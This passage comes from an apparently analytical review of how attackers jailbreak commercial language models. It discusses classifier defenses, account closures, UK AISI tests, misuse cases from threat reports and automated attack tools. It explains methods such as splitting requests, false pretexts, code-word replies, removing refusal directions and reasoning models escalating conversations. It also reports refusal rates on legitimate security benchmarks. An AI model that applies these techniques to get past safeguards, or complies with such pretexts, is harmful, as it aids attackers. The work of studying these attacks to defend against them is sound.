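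The Anthropic team found two weaknesses in the separate screening. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble them, or have the model reply in code words that look innocent to a classifier that reads only the reply. Both tricks can make the answers worse. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

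The team therefore switched to a classifier that reads each reply as the model writes it, together with the preceding conversation. This took more computation, so they added a first stage, a classifier that needs less computation, to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious cases. A false alarm in the first stage wastes some computation but doesn't refuse anyone. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the answering model already produces internally. It adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

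People tested each system by trying to find a single jailbreak that would work on eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
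| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the system in the first row added about as much overhead as the original system's 23%, the final system adds less than 1%. It refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct.

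The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving in cost. Even if the final system were no more robust than the first, a test of 198,000 queries would have produced at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the rewards offered and the Claude model protected.

Still, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. At that level, an attacker would spend far more on skilled time than on queries. Testers also found no such jailbreak in the official test of the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the bounty program later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

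### Conversations and accounts

A classifier that reads the whole exchange should also help against gradual escalation. An attacker can respond by splitting the work across several conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, according to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Once a provider can link requests to an account, it can close the account. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and gets the account closed 20% of the time, and a successful attempt never closes it. The chance that an account succeeds before closure is

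$$\frac{p}{p+q}=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.20}=\frac{1}{21}$$

where *q* is the chance of closure. A success therefore takes about 21 accounts on average. The attacker still needs 100 attempts on average, but gets through only about five per account. If an account costs *a*, the cost per success becomes

$$\frac{c}{p}+a\,\frac{p+q}{p}$$

At 0.05 cents per attempt, the 100 attempts cost about five cents. If each new account costs $2 in fees and effort, the 21 accounts cost $42. Closing accounts can therefore make an attack hundreds of times more expensive, even if it stops no extra attempts. It adds little to the cost if accounts are free or the attacker has a supply of stolen ones.

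The provider also has to avoid closing the accounts of ordinary customers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests at random. A customer who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so closing accounts at the first flag would shut out many ordinary customers. If the provider waits for five flags, the chance of closing that customer's account falls to about one in 5,800.

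Waiting for several flags before closing an account also helps the attacker. If the classifier flags 20% of the attacker's attempts and the provider closes the account at the fifth flag, the attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding before each account is closed, and needs about five accounts instead of the 21 needed if the first flag closed the account. Flags on legitimate users also cluster, so a biologist may collect five in an afternoon while most people never get one.

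A rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, mainly affects attacks that need many attempts. At 500 requests a day, 10,000 best-of-N attempts take 20 days on one account or one day on 20 accounts. The same limit would hardly affect a ten-message conversation or a single many-shot prompt, although a cap on prompt length could stop the many-shot prompt.

These numbers are hypothetical, and developers publish little about how quickly they detect attackers and close their accounts. Most published tests leave out these defenses, so they may overstate how easily an ordinary user could repeat an attack thousands of times.

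### How hard the strongest systems are to break

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The first system's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes to break using a publicly known weakness, while the second's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

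The improvement was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) contrasted five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. In UK AISI's data, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into defenses.

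Seven hours is a long time to spend on one question, but the average time per success falls each time the attacker reuses the jailbreak, until the developer blocks it. A quick response therefore matters as well as a strong defense.

OpenAI's 2026 systems still had this problem. The Decoder reported that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 documentation that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

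This seems to conflict with the random search by Timm and colleagues, which found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol. But their search used fixed templates, while UK AISI's experts could adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI had also fixed the reported attacks before Timm and colleagues ran their test.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost more than $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5 (or $24 for cyberattacks alone). These estimates fairly compare how well the models resist untargeted search, but a skilled attacker wouldn't work that way. In February 2026, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It relies on repeated queries to the target, which the random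 search excluded by design.

Adaptive attacks also did much better in Franco's tests of Anthropic's models. The fixed disguises had almost always failed against Claude Opus 4.8, but *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the web version of the study, reports that the strongest adaptive search succeeded on at least 11% of requests. The adaptive search did better partly because it made several attempts at each request.

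Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was harder to break. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours on it in a bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak. It also reported that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

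The security company 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because 0DIN had to stop early when Anthropic suspended access to the model under a US government directive, within days of launch.

### The cost to legitimate users

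Fable 5's classifiers cover much more than the weapons questions that earlier classifiers blocked. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. An attacker who then defeats Opus 4.8's own safeguards gets help only from that weaker model. The attacker also learns from the notice that the classifier caught the attempt, and can use that information in the next one.

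At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests refused by the earlier classifiers, because a session can contain many requests. But Anthropic did deliberately accept more mistakes. Its classifiers block what it calls a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for previous models. At first, the margin for biology was so wide that the system rerouted most biology requests. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

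The effect of defenses is clearest in security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its runs and solved the rest, and Fable 5 refused all 117 of its runs before taking any action.

Some of these refusals are correct, since the classifiers are meant to block help with hacking. But security professionals use the same techniques to test their own systems, and a classifier often can't distinguish them from attackers. Anthropic gives some security professionals access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions. For everyone else, the restrictions have loosened only slightly. Fable 5.1, a later version, has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

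## What attackers are known to use

The best evidence about real attackers comes from the companies that run the models, because they can read conversations and link them to accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse they detect. But they choose which cases to describe and rarely publish the conversations.

### Cases in the threat reports

The most detailed recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It has about 40 case studies of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Many of the case studies don't mention a refusal. The table lists the main cases in which Anthropic describes how people got past safeguards or avoided them.

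| Who | Method | Any repetition, long context or escalation? |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Split the work into harmless-looking web development tasks | Many small sessions, no escalation reported |
| Missile engineers in Yemen | Hid the purpose and divided the work between sessions | Many sessions, no escalation reported |
| Company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Negotiated milder wording after refusals | Several tries, number not given |
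| User linked to a Chinese police academy | Prompted again after a refusal | At least one retry, number not given |
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Replaced a refused request with a vaguer one | One change of approach |
| Platform serving virologists | Sent refused prompts to a competitor's model | None reported |
| Fake dating apps | Made the deception look like ordinary role-play | Millions of messages, but not to overcome refusals |
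| AI lab copying Claude's reasoning | Tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique | Repetition on a large scale |

The Iranian case is the only one with a reported refusal rate. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the developer broke the project into smaller pieces. Sending the same request ten times would have worked 65% of the time if every attempt had a 10% chance of success, but the 10% is an average over different requests, and some may have had no chance at all. Splitting the project also produced working parts of a program, which a single successful reply might not have done.

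Splitting a task can look like Crescendo, since both spread an attack over many messages. A Crescendo conversation eventually reaches a request that the model would have refused at the start. An attacker who splits a task may never make such a request, because each part is harmless and the attacker combines the parts elsewhere.

Two cases could be closer to gradual escalation. The user linked to the police academy asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user then got it to name ten private citizens as targets for state control. The Malaysian operation kept negotiating over wording until it could continue building its platform. Anthropic doesn't publish either exchange, so it's unclear whether the users escalated step by step, argued with the model or just asked again.

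The largest earlier case used both a false pretext and task splitting. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The group told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and broke the attack into small technical tasks. Claude made thousands of requests to the targets' systems, but this repetition was part of the hacking, not the jailbreak.

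### False pretexts

Google's Threat Intelligence Group has documented attackers' use of pretexts most clearly. Its November 2025 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers posed as students, among others, to get past Gemini's safeguards. In one case, Google says, someone asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal hacking competition, and got useful help.

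iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a China-linked attacker who began prompts by claiming to be working on a competition problem. A single refusal apparently led the attacker to this jailbreak, which they then reused for several weeks for phishing, breaking into systems and writing tools to control hacked web servers.

Attackers were still using the pretexts in 2026. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and invented a research project to explain its questions about routers. This combines a persona with a scenario, two of the elements that worked well together in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*.

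Google also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware with a built-in prompt for Gemini. The prompt gives the model a harmless persona and presents the task as a geometry problem about the positions of buttons on a screen. The malware then uses Gemini's answers to operate the victim's phone. A built-in jailbreak has to work reliably on many devices without anyone adjusting it, so a best-of-N prompt would be a poor choice because even a successful one often fails when sent again.

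OpenAI's cases are similar. The June 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers ten operations. In one, a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation to make one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. This is task-splitting across accounts, so even a provider that reviews an account's full history would see only one piece of the work.

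The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another group of Russian-speaking malware developers. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malicious code, so they asked for general-purpose components and assembled those themselves.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's plan.

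Seven of the eight cases listed in that report involve scams or covert influence campaigns. Much of this work is translating messages, writing social media posts and answering people politely. A model has little reason to refuse these tasks unless their purpose is apparent. The fake dating apps, for example, sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, and Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

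### Large numbers of requests

The closest known case to a scale-based attack is an AI lab's experiment in extracting Claude's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Anthropic tries to keep these traces hidden, and the lab wanted them as training material for its own model. It sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger operation.

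This counts as a jailbreak, although the lab wasn't after harmful answers. Unlike a best-of-N attacker, the lab was searching for reusable techniques, as Timm and colleagues did with their random templates. It also had an unusually good reason to search, because a technique that works can produce millions of training examples, while someone who wants a single phishing email needs only one answer.

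Similar operations show that real attackers can send far more requests than best-of-N needs. Anthropic reports that a campaign by people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that rate, 10,000 best-of-N attempts would take about five minutes. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another.

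Closing accounts therefore hinders a well-organized attacker less than it would an ordinary user. Hacking groups also steal companies' API keys for paid AI services. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. An attacker using stolen keys pays nothing for extra attempts.

Google has also seen attackers use large volumes of prompts. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google tracked over 100,000 prompts designed to expose and copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems countered them automatically.

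Two cases in the May 2026 report superficially resemble best-of-N and many-shot jailbreaking. In one, APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze different software vulnerabilities and check attack code, not to get one request past a refusal.

In the other case, attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude's coding tool that draws on more than 85,000 real vulnerability reports. Google says the reports make the model analyze code more like an expert through in-context learning. They might also make refusals less likely, as Kim and colleagues found with some long contexts, but Google doesn't report that effect, so this case is only possibly a jailbreak.

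Repeated attempts may become more common even if nobody chooses repetition as a jailbreak method. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to systems of several AI agents that work on their own. A program that automatically retries failed steps could also retry refused requests, perhaps with different wording each time. Investigators might then find a pattern much like best-of-N or PAIR, even though the person running the operation didn't know about either method.

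### Prompts from forums and chat logs

Threat reports concentrate on serious cases, while collections of jailbreak prompts cover many more people, including those who only want to see whether a jailbreak works. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), one of the first such collections, sorted 78 prompts from the web by technique, allowing a prompt to belong to more than one group.

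| Technique | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending, such as playing a character | 76 | 97% |
| Claiming special privileges, such as a mode without rules | 14 | 18% |
| Shifting attention, such as presenting the request as a translation | 5 | 6% |

Shen and colleagues sorted the most similar jailbreak prompts in their much larger collection into 131 groups. People increasingly shared jailbreaks on prompt-collection websites rather than forums, which makes it easier to copy one without knowing how it works. These prompts targeted the models of 2022 and 2023, and many would fail today, but the collections still show what people considered worth sharing.

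*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) looked for jailbreaks in logs of real chatbot conversations, because people don't post everything they try. It extracted about 105,000 uses of a jailbreak tactic and grouped them into 5,700 clusters. The tactics were far more varied than the well-known DAN prompts suggest, and users often combined several in one prompt.

The logs came from free public services whose users had agreed to let researchers use their conversations. A careful criminal would avoid such services, so the logs mostly show what curious or frustrated users do. They are better evidence of which tactics people think of than of which ones lead to serious harm.

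All of these collections would tend to miss scale-based attacks. People have little reason to post a best-of-N prompt, since others could rarely reuse it. Grouping similar prompts in a log could reduce a thousand scrambled copies of a request to a single entry. A study that examines messages one at a time can miss gradual escalation, as can a filter that works the same way.

Existing data could fill part of this gap. WildChat, a public collection of conversation logs, includes timestamps and anonymized IP addresses. A researcher could search it for bursts of nearly identical requests and for conversations in which a user returns to a refused subject in milder terms. The results would apply only to people willing to have their chats recorded, but they would show whether ordinary users discover these methods on their own.

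### Contests

Contests attract skilled people and record both failed and successful attempts, but prizes and rules strongly affect what contestants try. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, more than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts. Most tasks required them to make a model print a fixed phrase despite its instructions. This tests a skill related to jailbreaking but involves no harmful information.

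The HackAPrompt rules gave more points for shorter prompts, so contestants had a good reason to avoid anything like a many-shot prompt. But the rules also led some contestants to write very long prompts. One model tended to add words after the required phrase, so they filled almost the whole context window to leave room for only the phrase. This trick would not help an attacker outside the contest who wants a long answer.

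In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by its Constitutional Classifiers. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it, and four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and instructions designed to manipulate the system.

Contestants averaged nearly 900 exchanges each, which shows that motivated people will make many attempts. They could learn from every reply, so the count isn't evidence that they used best-of-N. Anthropic also offered its largest reward for a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight levels, so a contestant had little reason to make thousands of random attempts at one question when the resulting prompt would probably fail on the next.

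Contests that allow conversations produce gradual attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues analyzed a red-teaming challenge and compiled 1,364 multi-turn adversarial conversations in Italian to study cases where the harmful aim emerges slowly. The paid red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study also used several turns in most of their successful attacks. Skilled people therefore use this approach when they have time and a chat interface, but neither group risked losing an account or being arrested.

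### Avoiding a jailbreak altogether

Someone who wants harmful output can remove the safety training from an open-weight model instead of jailbreaking one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a particularly cheap way to do this in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model's refusals depended heavily on one pattern in its internal activity. Removing that pattern largely stopped the refusals and had little effect on the model's other abilities.

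People share such modified models online, so most users don't have to modify one themselves. They have no account to lose and no filter to get past, and nearly every request succeeds at the first attempt. The main drawbacks are the hardware needed to run the model and any difference in ability from the best commercial models.

A few cases in the threat reports involve local models. A consultant used Claude to write software for a mass surveillance system in Mali, but the finished system ran on locally installed models, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. A Chinese researcher who built military targeting software with Claude also connected it to a privately run model. Anthropic doesn't say that either wanted to avoid refusals. Secrecy or reliability would be an equally good reason to keep such a system off a foreign company's servers.

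Other attackers switched between commercial models because of safeguards. The platform for virologists automatically sent sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models, and its developers wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose those models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

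Having to use a weaker model can set an attacker back. A researcher planning work on bird flu used only older or smaller Claude models, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis, planning and editing. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment fits the models' known abilities.

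Attackers commonly use several models even when none has refused a request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that they may use different models at different stages of their work. A provider can then see only part of an operation, and a conversation that ends suddenly could mean that the attacker gave up or that another model complied.

Criminals can also pay someone else to get around the safeguards. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious services built on language models. Some used models without safety training, while others put a jailbreak prompt in front of a commercial model. The study identified eight underlying models and recovered 182 jailbreak prompts for public models.

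The same business was still operating in 2026. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, a service sold as an independent model that actually relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers pay for answers and never see the jailbreak. If a seller found that random repetition worked, they could be using best-of-N without knowing it.

Advertisements are weak evidence of what a criminal service can do, because sellers may lie about what they provide. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly used a different model and stole its customers' login details.

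### What this evidence misses

None of the cases found in the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google involves using best-of-N or many-shot jailbreaking to obtain harmful answers, but attackers may still use these methods. Even if Anthropic's 40 or so recent cases were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with such attacks making up as much as 7% of all cases. The sample is far from random, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity and that these cases are not typical misuse.

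Anthropic's selection of novel cases to publish affects the evidence in both directions. A real attacker using best-of-N would be novel, so Anthropic would have some reason to publish the case. But thousands of garbled requests about weapons are easy to notice, so automated systems might block them and close the account long before an investigator looked for a larger operation behind it, and a failed attack by an unknown person makes a poor case study.

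The companies also can't report attacks they have no record of. Providers agree not to keep some business customers' conversations, and the virologists' platform used such an arrangement to hide its content. When attackers run a model on their own computers, their conversations never reach a provider.

In an earlier report, from August 2025, Anthropic argued that its cases probably reflect patterns of misuse across all leading models. The similar cases from Google and OpenAI support this claim for pretexts and task-splitting. They provide less evidence about repetition, because an attacker who plans to send thousands of requests would choose a model with weak safeguards from a company that monitors its accounts less closely.

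A company could provide better evidence without publishing anyone's conversations. Anthropic has already summarized the activity of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For accounts like these, it could report how often users tried again after a refusal, whether the next message was a copy, a rewording or a smaller task, and how many tries came before the first success. Including accounts that never succeeded would help most, since they are least likely to appear in a threat report.

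## Which distinctions predict real-world use

Apruzzese and colleagues offer an economic explanation for the attacks people are known to use. Attackers have limited time and money, so they choose the method that gets the result they want with the least effort. Computing an attack usually takes more effort than guessing, so they do so only when guesses have failed and the result is worth the extra effort.

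Their main evidence comes from phishing. In July 2022, a security company's detector, which uses image classifiers to recognize fake login pages, could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the team went through 4,600 of them until they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. The phishers had used old, easy tricks, such as blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping images (20) and leaving out the company's name (16).

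This sample would not include any page that the detector confidently accepted, because such a page would never have reached the analysts. The phishers also had no access to the detector's gradients, and could have seen its decisions only by subscribing to the company's product and waiting for their page to appear on its blocklist. The result therefore can't distinguish a preference for simple methods from a lack of access. Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their conference slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

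If the argument holds for jailbreaks, attackers will start with a plain request, a pretext or a copied prompt, stop at the first thing that works, and hardly ever use GCG to compute a suffix. The known cases fit this prediction. One attacker got Gemini to comply by inventing a hacking competition and reused that pretext for weeks, and none of the cases involves a computed suffix.

The claim that attackers choose the cheapest option can't be proved wrong if researchers decide afterwards that whatever attackers used must have been the cheapest. To test it, researchers need to measure in advance how much money and effort each option takes, and they rarely do. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

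A 2021 contest shows how much the choice of measure matters. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass all of them, and the rankings also rewarded teams for using few queries. Four teams got a perfect score, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. By that measure, the winners were 31 times as efficient as the fourth team. But the winners were two experts who finished on day 42, while one person took third place in 12 days. The fourth team probably automated its attack and spent little human effort on it. (The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their work.)

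The fourth team's method resembles best-of-N and may have taken the least human time of the four. The winners had also planned an attack with many queries, but dropped it when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. Attackers therefore consider what an attack requires, but the attack that suits them best depends on whether they are short of queries, skill or time.

### Other properties that could predict use

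If the main obstacle is skill, best-of-N should be nearly as common as copied prompts among people who can run a script. If the main obstacle is access, we should see personas and gradual escalation from people with only a chat window, repetition and long prompts as well from people with an API, and gradient-based attacks only from people with the model's weights.

If attackers choose methods by cost per success, they will use different methods for different models and rely on repetition mainly where safeguards are weak. If visibility to monitoring matters more, attackers with a valuable account will avoid methods that produce a long series of refusals, while those with stolen or disposable accounts won't care.

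If reusability matters most, attackers will search hard for a jailbreak only when they can use it many times. If ready-made tools matter most, use of an attack should jump when somebody packages it, even though the attack itself hasn't changed. If easier substitutes matter most, people will jailbreak a model only when it can do something that an unrestricted model can't.

The table compares six attacks on these properties. A question mark means the entry is a judgment based on how the attack works rather than on measurements, and "no figure" or "unknown" means evidence is missing. The costs come from tests on models that are now obsolete.

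| Attack | Skill | Access | Cost per request | Visibility | Reuse after success | Ready-made version | Cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | None to copy, some to write | Chat window | Almost nothing to copy | High once widely shared | Many requests, until blocked | Prompt websites | A simple pretext |
| Best-of-N | Running a script | API in practice | Cents for 100 attempts | High? | One request, unreliably | Published code | A reusable template |
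| Many-shot | Assembling examples | API for the basic form | No figure | High? | Same examples, new question | Public example data | The model that wrote the examples |
| Crescendo | Feel for conversation, or a tool | Chat window | No figure | Low? | Often works on other models | PyRIT | Splitting the task |
| PAIR | Running a script | API and an attacker model | About three cents | Medium? | Unknown | Research code? | A copied prompt |
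| GCG | Running machine-learning code | Weights of some model | Almost two hours on a GPU | None during the search, high afterwards? | Depends on the target | Research code? | Removing an open model's refusals |

The visibility column has the most question marks, although visibility may matter a great deal to an attacker. Only AI companies could fill it in, using their own records.

The table can't show which property matters most. Of the six attacks, only hand-written prompts have a long public record of use, so any column that separates them from the other five will seem to predict use perfectly. Attacks that have some properties expected to encourage use and others expected to discourage it are more informative.

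### Where the predictions conflict

Best-of-N should be common if people choose jailbreaks by the skill required or the cost per success, and rare if they choose by how visible the attempts are or whether a success can be reused. There is no known case of someone using it to get a harmful answer, which is evidence that skill and cost alone don't explain people's choices. The lack of cases is weaker evidence that visibility matters, because a provider that blocks a conspicuous attack early may never write about it. The AI lab that tried over 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning is a more informative case. It accepted thousands of visible failures, apparently because it could reuse any successful method on a large scale. This fits the reusability explanation well, but it is a single case.

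How much visibility matters also depends on where the attacker is working. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's spam defenses, the first of which looks only for signs of automation. It stops attacks that query the system repeatedly over a short time, before any classifier judges the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible and has to guess what to change.

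An AI company can treat automated traffic as a sign of abuse on its chat website, but less easily on its API, which it sells for automated use. There it has to look for suspicious content or an unusual number of refusals. Automated attacks such as best-of-N are therefore easiest to run through the API.

The lack of known cases of many-shot jailbreaking is better explained by the availability of substitutes, since the model that wrote the attack's examples may already be good enough for the attacker's purposes. The attack's low success rate on newer commercial models may also be a sufficient explanation by itself. The need for an API is a poor explanation, because ordinary developers have API access and some hacking groups steal it.

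Gradual escalation is the hardest case to explain. It needs only a chat window, looks like ordinary conversation and is available as a ready-made tool, so by almost every predictor it should be common. Yet the threat reports contain only two cases that might qualify. Perhaps attackers rarely need it because a pretext in a single message is enough. But its resemblance to ordinary conversation, which makes it attractive to attackers, also hides it from investigators, so it is the technique that the public record is most likely to undercount.

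GCG suffixes carry over unreliably to closed models, and on open models an attacker can simply remove the refusals instead. Making GCG easier to use would solve neither problem. The skill it requires wouldn't by itself prevent wide use, because one expert could make a suffix and thousands of people could paste it, as they did with DAN.

Reusability also has a drawback, because developers can learn to recognize a widely shared prompt. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. A popular persona prompt called AIM succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3 and on none with Llama 3. Llama 3 had answered 39% of the questions without any jailbreak, so adding AIM lowered the success rate.

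PAIR, which writes new prompts for each request, held up better when Chu and colleagues added defenses, and it still succeeded on more than 15% of questions with all eight defenses in place. A shared prompt should therefore be popular for a while and then fade. Attacks that generate new prompts should last longer but give people less to share.

### Tools as packaged expertise

The difficulty of inventing an attack matters little to someone who can download it. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related point in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said the expensive part of an adversarial attack is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them, not the optimization. If he is right, it is a mistake to separate simple from optimized attacks as if optimization were the main expense.

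A tool can automate much of a Crescendo attack. Microsoft's *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)*, a demonstration page for PyRIT, sets up the attack in a few dozen lines of code. The user supplies a goal and two models, and the program runs the conversation. The example allows seven turns and four retries after refusals, and Microsoft says it can take a few minutes.

With PyRIT, the user no longer needs skill at steering a conversation, but still has to write some code and have access to two models. Microsoft warns that the attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker model has no content moderation, and that even then it may fail. No report of a known misuse case mentions PyRIT.

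A provider could test whether tools increase use by searching its logs for Crescendo's typical pattern, in which a user withdraws a refused question and returns with a milder one. If the pattern became much more common soon after the attack was released in a toolkit, that would be good evidence that packaging predicts use. A steady rate would suggest that people who want to use gradual escalation work out how to do it themselves.

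### AI models as attackers

If an AI model plans the attack itself, an attacker could avoid even having to choose a tool. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and general instructions for reaching it. Without human help, each then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, starting with a greeting and escalating gradually. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success, and it required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

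The published success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counted as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded, so the rate doesn't describe a typical attack. With 360 replies per request, there were also many chances for a false positive.

The results for each target model are more useful. At least one of the four attackers succeeded 90% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o and 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet. All three models now have successors. Direct requests reached the top score at most 4% of the time, although one direct request takes much less effort than four long conversations.

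The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or switched roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking "an inexpensive activity accessible to non-experts". Their experiment supports this only partly. The attacking models' tactics, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose, came largely from the researchers' instructions, and the models added little. Writing those instructions took expertise, but anyone could then copy them. In that respect, the attacking model resembles PyRIT more than an independent expert. The experiment also didn't test whether non-experts could set it up.

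As target models improve, jailbreaking may come to depend less on personal skill and more on access to a strong attacker model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), a retitled version of the study with more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets, forecasts that human attackers will succeed less often as models become more capable. The forecast is crude because it represents a person as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. An exam score may reveal little about someone's skill at persuasion, and people can use AI to help them.

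The study measured attackers' abilities on "unlocked" versions of the models. Someone who has an unlocked model needs another model mainly for tasks the unlocked one can't do. The models that can do those tasks are more capable, and the unlocked model is least likely to break them.

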